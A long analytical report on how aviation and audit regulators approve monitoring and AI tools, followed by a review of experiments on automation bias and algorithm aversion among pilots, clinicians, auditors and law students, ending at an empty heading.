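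Seven tests is still very few. Even if a monitor detected the damage in all seven, the calculation used for a lawyer's clean searches would rule out only miss rates above about 35%. EASA accepts so few because the manufacturer should also understand why the damage causes vibration, test under harsh conditions and add safety factors. That is reasonable for a familiar type of failure, but much weaker if the engineers have misunderstood how the part fails, as they had with the planet gears. Seven tests on gears that flake would reveal little about whether the monitor can detect a crack beneath the surface.

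### The first years in service

After approval, the manufacturer checks its remaining assumptions against data from normal flying, in a period called controlled service introduction. It agrees a plan with EASA beforehand that covers what it will measure and the criteria for ending the period. The recommended minimum is eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. The manufacturer reviews progress about every 1,000 hours.

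The guidance suggests targets, which the manufacturer can adapt:

| Measure | Suggested target |
|---|---|
| Damage in service that the monitoring arrangements identify | 100% |
| Data reviews with some or all data missing | Under 0.1% |
| False alarms | Under 1 per 1,000 flight hours across the fleet |
| Alerts that turn out to require maintenance | More than 1 in 5 |
| System faults that make a monitoring function unavailable | Under 1 per 100,000 flight hours across the fleet |

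Even after 5,000 hours, the period doesn't end until the manufacturer has used the measurements and operators' feedback to show that it has met the objectives. The manufacturer must also investigate anything unexpected. If the results support a credit, EASA still has to agree to it. If they cast doubt on an assumption, the manufacturer must determine whether the monitor still works as intended and, where necessary, report the problem to the authority.

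This is a good way to find missing data, confusing instructions and too many false alarms, but a poor test of whether the monitor detects rare damage. Suppose the damage begins once in 100,000 flight hours, the rate that EASA's guidance accepts as low for catastrophic failures. The chance of it occurring in 5,000 hours is only about 5%. The 100% detection target applies only if damage occurs, so a manufacturer could finish the period without the monitor encountering any real damage.

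The service record is also too short to show that the system meets its reliability target. With no system faults in 5,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 faults per 10,000 hours, which is 60 times the target. Lowering the bound to the target with the same confidence would take 300,000 fault-free hours, so the reliability case has to rest mainly on engineering analysis and testing.

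Operators can normally use the credit before this period is over, so the evidence gathered before approval matters even more. If the manufacturer still needs service data to complete its case, EASA may grant only part of the credit, or none, until the data arrive. A hospital could similarly let a tool replace some checks at first and the rest only after it has met its targets.

### What a US airline has to do

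Even after the monitoring equipment is approved, an aircraft operator needs authorization from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it uses monitoring data to change its inspection programme or decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) explains what the operator needs, though the document itself is not legally binding.

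The operator gives at least 90 days' notice and identifies the aircraft, the systems it will monitor and the people responsible. The monitor must already have design approval for credit. An operator can pay the manufacturer or another company to run the programme, but it remains responsible for the result.

A person who uses monitoring data to decide that a particular aircraft is safe must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Someone who changes the inspection interval for a whole fleet needs training but may not need such a certificate, because that decision falls under the operator's certificate. This seems slightly odd, since a bad interval could affect far more aircraft than a bad decision about one landing gear.

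If the monitor's data are missing, the operator may have to go back to the manual inspection. It therefore needs access to the right tools, as well as staff who can still do the inspection. This is easy to promise when the monitor is new but harder after staff have gone several years without practice.

The guidance also rules out using a monitor in place of a required inspection item, however good the monitor is. These items are inspections of work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, and someone other than the person who did the work must carry them out.

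Operators without a formal system for tracking how well their maintenance works need another way to report two kinds of error to the manufacturer and the FAA: faults that the monitor should have detected but maintenance staff found instead, and alerts that workshop tests did not confirm. Such reports would have helped Super Puma operators learn which alerts to trust. But an operator that removes most inspections will find fewer of the faults the monitor misses, just as a lawyer who stops looking up citations will find fewer errors in them.

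### Machine learning in the hangar

Around the end of 2023, the industry group that develops maintenance programmes for airliners was asking "how far we can rely on AI to replace classic maintenance tasks", according to minutes on EASA's website. Part of the answer is in the 2024 helicopter guidance, which allows alerts based on machine learning, such as those from software that learns what is normal across a fleet and flags departures from it. If a manufacturer wants credit for these alerts, the alerts must pass the same tests as a simple threshold. Engineers are not allowed to rely on alerts that have not passed for credit, or even to use them to dismiss an alert from an approved system.

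The investigation of the 2009 accident shows why the same tests are appropriate. GE Aviation's fleet-learning software had done better than traditional thresholds in two in-service trials. When investigators had the company run it on G-REDL's data, it found nothing connected with the failed gear. The software could analyse only the indicators it received, and those looked normal. Better analysis can help find signs of damage that people overlook, but only if the sensors have picked them up.

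EASA also has a broader scheme for AI in aviation, based on what is left for people to do. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight |
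| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

A tool that suggests which bearing to inspect would probably be Level 1. One that automatically cancelled an inspection while an engineer supervised would be closer to Level 2. The level does not show how heavily people rely on the tool in practice.

Most of the AI-specific material is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of its third concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which adds Level 3 systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). An airline cannot treat either document as permission to remove an inspection.

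The conference paper also sets out a principle for AI tools that maintenance companies and other approved organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, EASA thinks the organisation should have to qualify the tool, with more evidence where the risk is higher.

Fully verifying a tool's output can be difficult. Suppose software marks possible dents in photographs of an aircraft's skin, and an inspector examines every mark. The inspector will catch the false alarms but not the dents that the software missed. To verify the whole output, someone would also have to examine the unmarked areas, preferably before seeing the marks, and the software would then save little time. Checking only a sample of the unmarked areas, as lawyers do with discarded documents, would not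 catch every missed dent.

The principle works better where an answer is much easier to check than to find. A mechanic who asks a program for a torque setting can look it up in the approved manual, but this verifies only the setting. If the program left out a later bulletin that changes the procedure, the mechanic will not find that out from the manual page.

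## Regulators' reviews of accounting firms: how audit tools are certified

An accounting firm tests and certifies a new tool itself, and its regulator reviews how well firms do this. The firm does not need the regulator's permission to rely on the tool, unlike an aviation company seeking maintenance credit.

### Scoring every entry in the ledger

A journal entry records an amount moving from one of a company's accounts to another. A manager who wants to inflate profits may need only a few false entries among hundreds of thousands of real ones. Auditors have long looked for false entries with simple rules, such as picking out those posted at odd hours. Newer tools score every entry. In April 2023, KPMG (2023) announced that it would build one of these tools, made by the software company MindBridge, into its audit platform. MindBridge advertises 32 algorithms that assess each entry in the ledger.

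In *AI in audit* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes an imaginary tool of this kind. The firm in the example can choose between two models. One uses statistics to find entries that are unusual compared with the rest of the ledger. The other is a neural network that learns the normal patterns in the client's transactions and looks for departures from them. With either model, the tool has to show which features made an entry look unusual, so that the auditors know what to check.

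An unusual entry may be legitimate, and the model may treat false entries as normal if someone has posted them to the wrong account every week for years. The firm therefore adds fixed rules, including one that flags odd combinations of accounts. Each entry gets a total score from the rules and the model, and auditors must investigate every entry that scores above a threshold.

Suppose breaking a rule adds 4 points to an entry's score, the model adds between 0 and 8, and auditors investigate entries that score at least 9. An entry that breaks one rule and gets 3 points from the model scores 7, so auditors don't have to investigate it. Lowering the threshold to 7 would catch it, perhaps along with hundreds of harmless entries.

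In the FRC's example, the tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description. The auditors find that the values are correct, then realise that the entries the tool treated as normal may be the odd ones. They check those entries and find that the transactions are genuine but the descriptions are wrong.

A false alarm takes up some of the auditors' time. A missed entry is more serious because they may mistake the lack of an alert for evidence that the ledger is clean, and sign the accounts.

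Missed entries are also hard to measure. Lawyers can sample the documents that their software discards, but false entries are usually too rare for sampling to work well. If auditors check 3,000 unflagged entries from a ledger of a million and find no fraud, they can use the rule of three to exclude only rates above 0.1%, so the ledger could still contain up to about 1,000 false entries. The firm in the example tests its tool on a mixture of real and synthetic data. A firm can plant false entries in synthetic data and count how many the tool finds, but this tests only the kinds of fraud that the testers thought of.

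### What the FRC found at the six largest firms

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify their audit tools. The regulator asked the firms for information in April 2024, met each of them that summer, read their policies and followed a small sample of tools through the process. The results, published in June 2025, mostly describe how the firms worked in 2024. The FRC reviewed the firms' procedures, and its report does not show how often any tool is wrong.

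Most of the firms had well-established procedures, though some had not written them down as formal policies. A new tool usually went through four stages:

1. Staff made a formal business case, which all six firms required before they would buy or develop software.
2. The firm tested the tool. It might compare the tool's output with the output it expected, or review the code.
3. A few audit teams often tried the tool in a pilot. Some firms chose lower-risk clients that were not "public interest entities", a category that includes listed companies and banks.
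4. After approval, the firm certified the tool again if it changed.

A small private company's ledger may look nothing like a bank's, so a good result in a lower-risk pilot is little evidence of how well the tool will work in a bank's audit.

The fourth stage depends on someone noticing that a change matters. Firms typically left this to the tool's "owner", the staff member responsible for it. Two firms made owners confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. The FRC praised one firm for requiring recertification at least every three years, even if the tool had stayed the same. A time limit allows for changes in the firm's clients and methods, but it helps less with a product that the vendor updates continuously without version numbers. For such products, the FRC asks firms in *AI in audit* to document how they ensure the tool stays suitable.

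Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template. The others told the FRC that they covered limitations in training and guidance. But firms generally gave formal training only for tools they expected many teams to use, so users of a less common tool might have only a written note. If the template lists the limitations, the people approving the tool have to consider them too.

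Some firms did not require central certification for tools that only a few teams used, and left those teams to assess them. Some older tools had also never been through the formal process, although the firms said they had tested them at the time.

The biggest gap was that no firm formally measured whether its tools made audits better. Firms mainly counted how many teams used a tool, often to work out how many licences to buy. One firm reported usage against targets, which encourage managers to promote a tool whether or not it works. A firm could learn more by having a second team select entries without the tool on a sample of audits and comparing what each team found. This would show whether the old method still catches things that the tool misses, although it would not reveal every missed fraud.

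The firms also admitted that their procedures might not deal with the particular risks of AI. Some already used machine learning to analyse whole ledgers, while generative AI was limited to chatbots and similar aids. The firms were planning changes, and the FRC urged them to make them as soon as possible.

### The 2026 guidance on language models and agents

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, deals with newer tools. PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* reports that the FRC meant it to codify good practice, not to respond to problems it had found in audits. The FRC divides the risks into three:

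- **Deficient output.** The tool gets something wrong, for example by inventing a fact or leaving one out.
- **Misuse of output.** The output is right, but the auditor misunderstands it. A tool might summarise the leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor might take this for a summary of everything in them.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but the instructions do not meet auditing standards. A firm might, for instance, overestimate how much a quick automated look at every transaction proves.

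The FRC suggests four groups of safeguards against deficient output: careful design, certification, staff training and rules on use, and human review. Agents need particular care because each step builds on earlier ones. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 10% of its runs will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁰) unless something catches it. The guidance therefore describes "control points" where a person reviews the work so far or authorises the next action.

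A firm certifies a tool for a particular use, which makes sense for language models because one that summarises minutes well may judge contracts poorly. Firms usually cannot inspect a model's training data or internal logic, so they have to rely more on testing its output. The FRC suggests testing with ordinary, unusual and diverse cases, and with cases that target known weaknesses.

The guidance also lists more reasons to recertify a tool than most firms used in 2024. Besides a significant update, the reasons include a change in how the tool is used, performance problems, new standards or policies, and the passage of time.

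Before full certification, a firm can release a tool to a few teams, which often still carry out the full normal procedure as well. Unlike in a silent trial, the auditors can see the tool's output, which may influence their own work.

The FRC lets firms relax some safeguards when others are strong. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, tests of the firm's prompts are less informative and the review may need to be more thorough. In one of the guidance's two examples, a tool summarises a client's board minutes but the auditors still read the minutes themselves, so the firm can accept more mistakes from the tool than it could if they relied on the summary alone.

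### An example: choosing which contracts to check

The other example has much less human review. Auditors who check a company's revenue often read a sample of its contracts. An imaginary firm builds a tool to select the contracts where the revenue is most likely to be wrong:

1. Software splits each contract into labelled passages.
2. A language model extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some are clear signs in themselves, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term.
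3. Others need judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. The model assesses each kind with a separate prompt.
4. A calculator combines the results into a risk score, using weights set with the help of accounting specialists.
5. Auditors check every contract that scores above a threshold.

The firm tests each prompt separately, then the whole tool, on contracts from different industries and with different wording. It includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model refers them to a person. It also checks whether real and invented combinations of risks produce sensible scores.

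Once the tool is in use, nobody checks whether it has sorted each contract correctly. Auditors answer the questions that the model refers to them and check that the selection fits what they know about the company. Because people correct so little of the output, the FRC considers performance in testing "a good proxy" for performance in use. That holds only if the client's contracts resemble those in the tests. A similar assumption failed badly in hospitals with Epic's first sepsis model. Referrals are also an unreliable safeguard, because they depend on the model flagging its uncertain answers, and the FRC warns that these tools can sound confident when they are wrong.

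The firm decides how good the tool must be by starting with how much assurance it needs about revenue, subtracting what its other checks provide, and considering how thoroughly auditors will examine the selected contracts. The FRC gives no figures, but an example shows why it accepts that an imperfect tool can be better than the alternative. Suppose that 50 of a client's 1,000 contracts have revenue recorded wrongly, and the auditors have time to check 100. A random sample would contain about 5 of the 50, while a tool that missed half of them would still include 25 in its selection. The real improvement would be smaller because auditors already tend to choose riskier contracts.

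One advantage of random samples is that auditors can use them to estimate how common bad contracts are. If they find 5 bad contracts in a random 100, they can estimate that about 5% of all the contracts are bad. They can't make that estimate from the contracts the tool selects. If they find nothing wrong with those, either all the contracts are fine or the tool missed the bad ones.

In the FRC's example, auditors have to watch for signs of trouble in the unselected contracts while they check the selected ones. Checking some of the unselected contracts too would be safer. A random sample of 100 from the remaining 900 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 25 that the tool missed. This would double the work, but a firm could do it on a few audits each year to find out whether the tool still performs as it did in testing.

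### What US rules cover

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has not yet written rules specifically for AI, but in June 2024 it adopted rule amendments on "technology-assisted analysis", which means using software to analyse electronic information. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the amendments are meant to make it less likely that an auditor who uses such software will sign a report without enough evidence.

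The amendments set out what auditors should consider when they investigate items identified in a detailed test. They also require that an analysis used for two purposes achieve both. For example, an analysis of all sales might suggest that sales to one customer are risky, which helps the auditor decide where to look but does not by itself show whether those sales were real. Other changes cover electronic information, such as bank records, that a company has received from outside and passed on to its auditor.

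The board set the amendments to apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For a company that uses the calendar year, the amendments first affect the 2026 accounts, which auditors will mostly sign in 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the amendments have improved audits.

The amendments deliberately leave out AI-specific matters. They also leave out how a firm evaluates its tools, which is the subject of the FRC's review. If a tool scores journal entries, for example, the amendments help determine what the auditor does about flagged entries, but not how the firm shows that the tool flags the right ones. That falls under the firm's quality control system. The PCAOB's amended standard on quality control, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026.

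The PCAOB has been researching data and technology since 2017. In its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), audit firms said they used generative AI mainly for administration and research, and some barred it from audit procedures. They attributed these limits to concerns about privacy and reliability, and generally did not see the board's standards as an obstacle. By November 2025, board member Christina Ho thought the regulator had fallen behind. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports her view that firms needed clear principles for validating models, keeping records and controlling quality.

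A year later, the project has still not led to a standard on AI. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input*, reports that the board kept data and technology on its research agenda in October, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) had recommended. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, staff also plan to write guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and auditors. The board lists the term alongside data analytics and automation, so the term probably means AI in general. The board has not given a date for the guidance.

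### Should the regulator set a pass mark?

Under the UK approach, a firm chooses the tests, decides how many errors are acceptable and judges whether the tool has passed. The FRC's guidance on AI is not binding, and inspectors still assess firms against the general auditing and quality standards. The risk of lawsuits gives firms good reason to be careful, but a tool can save them money immediately, and a fraud it misses may not be discovered for years, if ever.

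The case against a fixed pass mark is that tools and their uses differ too much. A 5% error rate might be acceptable in a summary of minutes that an auditor will read anyway, but not in a selection of contracts that nobody rechecks. Many of the tests also involve judging the quality of writing, which is hard to reduce to a percentage. In the ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who worked on the guidance, adds that no firm can guarantee that a tool will always give the right output.

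These are good arguments against using one threshold for every tool, but a firm can still set its own threshold before it starts testing. Helicopter manufacturers agree their criteria with EASA in advance, and an audit firm could decide beforehand that its tool may miss no more than 5 of 200 known risk indicators. The FRC already expects firms to record the criteria they use to measure a model's performance. If firms also had to record the threshold and when they set it, an inspector could tell whether they had relaxed it after seeing the results.

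Self-certification is hardest for small firms. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, points out that they lack the specialist teams the guidance describes and depend heavily on outside suppliers. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, says most AI tools in auditing are features that vendors have added to existing products, and he would have liked advice on what to ask those vendors. A minimum set of tests, or an independent body that tests each product once for all firms, might serve small firms better.

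The FRC's guidance mentions automation bias briefly in several places, although Clark also complains that it confines the subject to a single paragraph. The guidance also sets aside the risk that staff lose expertise over time. A firm would have much better grounds for deciding how far to cut back on review if it ran yearly experiments to measure how many of a tool's errors its reviewers caught.

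## Experiments on professionals who trust a tool too much or too little

A firm can measure how many of a tool's errors its reviewers catch by copying an experiment that psychologists have run since the 1990s. The psychologists give people cases with known answers, make the tool give wrong answers on some of them, and count how often people accept those wrong answers.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what the comparison group receives. Comparing people who get wrong advice with people who get none measures the harm the wrong advice does, but the difference is usually larger if the comparison group gets correct advice, because correct advice also helps. Researchers can also overcount automation bias by scoring single answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment on trainee doctors reading breast images, counted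 any answer that matched the tool's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although some of those trainees might have made the same mistake without the tool.

### Following bad advice and missing what the tool missed

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation in aircraft cockpits. They distinguished pilots' errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false warning, from errors of omission, such as overlooking a real problem because no warning appeared.

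*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. (Skitka gives the second group's accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. Telling people that a tool makes mistakes may therefore do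 little to stop them following it.

The aid still raised the students' overall score from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, so an employer who looked only at the total would have missed the new errors.

Trained pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one experiment shut down an engine after a false fire message. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who explained their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" supporting signs that had not been there. This is a reason to be careful with incident reports that rely on a professional's account of why they trusted a tool.

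### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

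| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), did better but still got only 45.5% of these cases right. That figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way because there were only five readers in the group. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests.

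All three groups also rejected some correct suggestions, getting nearly a fifth of those cases wrong. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 mammograms. The inexperienced readers scored about 62% (0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%), the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. Only the very experienced readers did better than the simulated AI, by about one percentage point.

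These figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the comparison is between wrong and right advice, not wrong advice and none. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that included unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. They therefore raised a suspicion 23 times with the AI, but would have raised about 11 of those anyway.

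The very experienced readers called the scans unremarkable 19 times out of 30, both with and without the AI. This is encouraging, but 30 readings from a few people are weak evidence that experts are immune to its influence, especially given the mammography result.

### Physicians with a flawed chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's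 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians graded the participants' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval from 8 to 20). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

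The 14 points are an average over six cases, only three of which contained chatbot errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that the chatbot's mistakes could mislead these physicians even after 20 hours of training. It does not show that they would have been better off without the chatbot, because nobody worked without AI, as in the mammography experiment.

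### Auditors who discounted the machine

People can also trust a tool too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors give less weight to evidence from an AI system than to the same evidence from a colleague. According to *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, the participants were 170 senior associates from the Big Four accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average.

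In one experiment, auditors checked an imaginary bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the allowance was too low and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices, and did not want to change the allowance. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but half were told that it came from the firm's human valuation specialists and half that it came from the firm's AI system.

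The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing the loans. The table shows the average adjustment the auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of its loan officers | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Systematic use of market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |

When the bank's method looked more objective, auditors whose firm's evidence came from an AI system proposed a little over half the adjustment proposed by those whose evidence came from a person. The source of the evidence made no significant difference when the bank relied on its loan officers' judgement. A client whose method looks objective but is biased might therefore find it easier to persuade auditors to discount evidence from an AI system than evidence from a person.

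Auditors in both groups agreed about equally that their firm considered the source of the evidence credible, at 5.6 out of 7 for the AI and 5.9 for the specialists. Staff may therefore discount a tool's evidence even when their firm endorses the tool.

The result is not especially robust. The researchers excluded 29 people who had answered questions about the set-up incorrectly, and the difference between the two rows was no longer statistically significant when those people were included. The estimate also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that auditors treated identical evidence differently, but not which group was closer to the truth. Only 4% of participants had used AI on an audit, so the aversion may fade as auditors get used to the technology.

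Aversion may also depend on how a firm describes the tool. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, by Ulla and Commerford, reports later experiments in which auditors were more willing to rely on advice from algorithms that learn. Gies College of Business (2025) advises firms to be open about how a system adapts and how uncertain its output is. A system that keeps learning is harder to certify, so a description that makes auditors trust it more could mislead them.

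### Law students with and without AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that gave law students one of two AI tools or none. The tools were Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which first works through a problem in steps. An early version of the study had 127 participants, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose in five of six tasks. The statistically significant productivity gains ranged from 50% to 130%.

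The earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using o1-preview produced some invented material, while students using Vincent, which looks up sources, produced about as much as students without AI. This suggests that looking up sources helps reduce invented material. But nobody planted errors in the tools' output, so the trial cannot show what share of errors the students would catch.

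Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a second trial, with about 100 students, that came closer to testing over-reliance. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds details of the tasks. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise an unfamiliar area of law from five sources, and did much better than the group working without it. Both groups then wrote a memo without AI, and the first group again did better. Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

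Students with strong drafts may have accepted changes they should have rejected. But the best drafts probably scored well partly because of luck in the writing or grading, so some would have scored lower on a second attempt anyway. No group revised without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the tool.

### When a person and a tool beat either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

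g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of scores

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The first comparison shows whether the tool is worth having for a doctor or auditor who has to sign the result and so cannot hand the whole job to the tool. The second matters to someone who is considering removing the human review or not using the tool at all.

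The averages hide a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better than the people, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three accuracy figures from each of two tasks in an earlier study:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
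|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations of people and AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, for example, can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

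Combining people and AI reduced performance when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). It seemed to improve performance when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically significant.

All these experiments predate the current models. As models improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews, where giving a person the final say lowers average accuracy. That alone does not justify removing the person, because an average counts all errors equally. A reviewer who introduces several harmless errors may also catch one that would have killed a patient.

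### Why a better tool may improve the result only slightly

Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half its errors, so the final result is wrong in 1% of cases. The vendor then releases a version that is wrong in 1% of cases, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only a fifth of its errors.

| | Tool's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
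| New version | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| A less improved version | 1.5% | 20% | 1.2% |

The new version makes half as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only a fifth. With the less improved version in the last row, the final result is worse than before, although the tool is better. In general, if the tool's error rate is e and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the share of cases left wrong is

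e × (1 − c)

If a tool makes errors in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half of them, errors remain in 1% of cases. Upgrading to a tool with a 1.5% error rate improves on that only if the reviewer still catches more than a third of the errors, since 1.5% × ⅔ = 1%.

Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as the radiologists and perhaps the law students did. If they do this to a share h of the tool's correct outputs, the share left wrong becomes

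e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

With the new version, a reviewer who wrongly changes only 1 correct output in 200 leaves about 1.3% of cases wrong, compared with 1% for the tool alone. This reviewer reduces errors overall only if they wrongly change fewer than about 1 correct output in 500.

The drop from a half to a fifth is only an illustration. The experiments above used tools that were wrong far more often than 1% or 2% of the time, so they do not show how fast people relax as a tool gets better. A hospital or firm would have to measure this for its own staff.

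### Which remedies have worked

Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are sensible, but the evidence for them is fairly weak.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. An explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad, a better result than in the trial in Pakistan. But the two studies may have used cases of different difficulty, so it is risky to assume that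 medical training is enough protection against bad advice.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. A reminder to "verify" next to each instruction also made no difference.

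Training about automation bias reduced only one of two kinds of error. Students who learned about both kinds followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the tool did not announce. This makes sense because people can check an instruction they are given, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the tool has missed. To catch those omissions, someone has to search the cases that the tool did not flag.

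General warnings also have a narrow effect. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students checked its summaries more often, but not its maths. Some said they already trusted it with maths, and some blamed the time limit.

A more promising approach is for the professional to decide before seeing the tool's output. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining diagnoses from people and AI worked better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. This supports deciding first only indirectly, since the researchers combined the answers and did not test whether a doctor would stick to a correct first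 opinion.

The possible gain is large. If a doctor is wrong in 5% of cases, a tool in 2%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.1%. Only one is wrong in another 6.8%, and someone has to settle those disagreements. In practice the gain will be smaller, because some cases are hard for both. The doctor also has to do the whole job first, so the tool saves little or no time.

### From a short experiment to daily work

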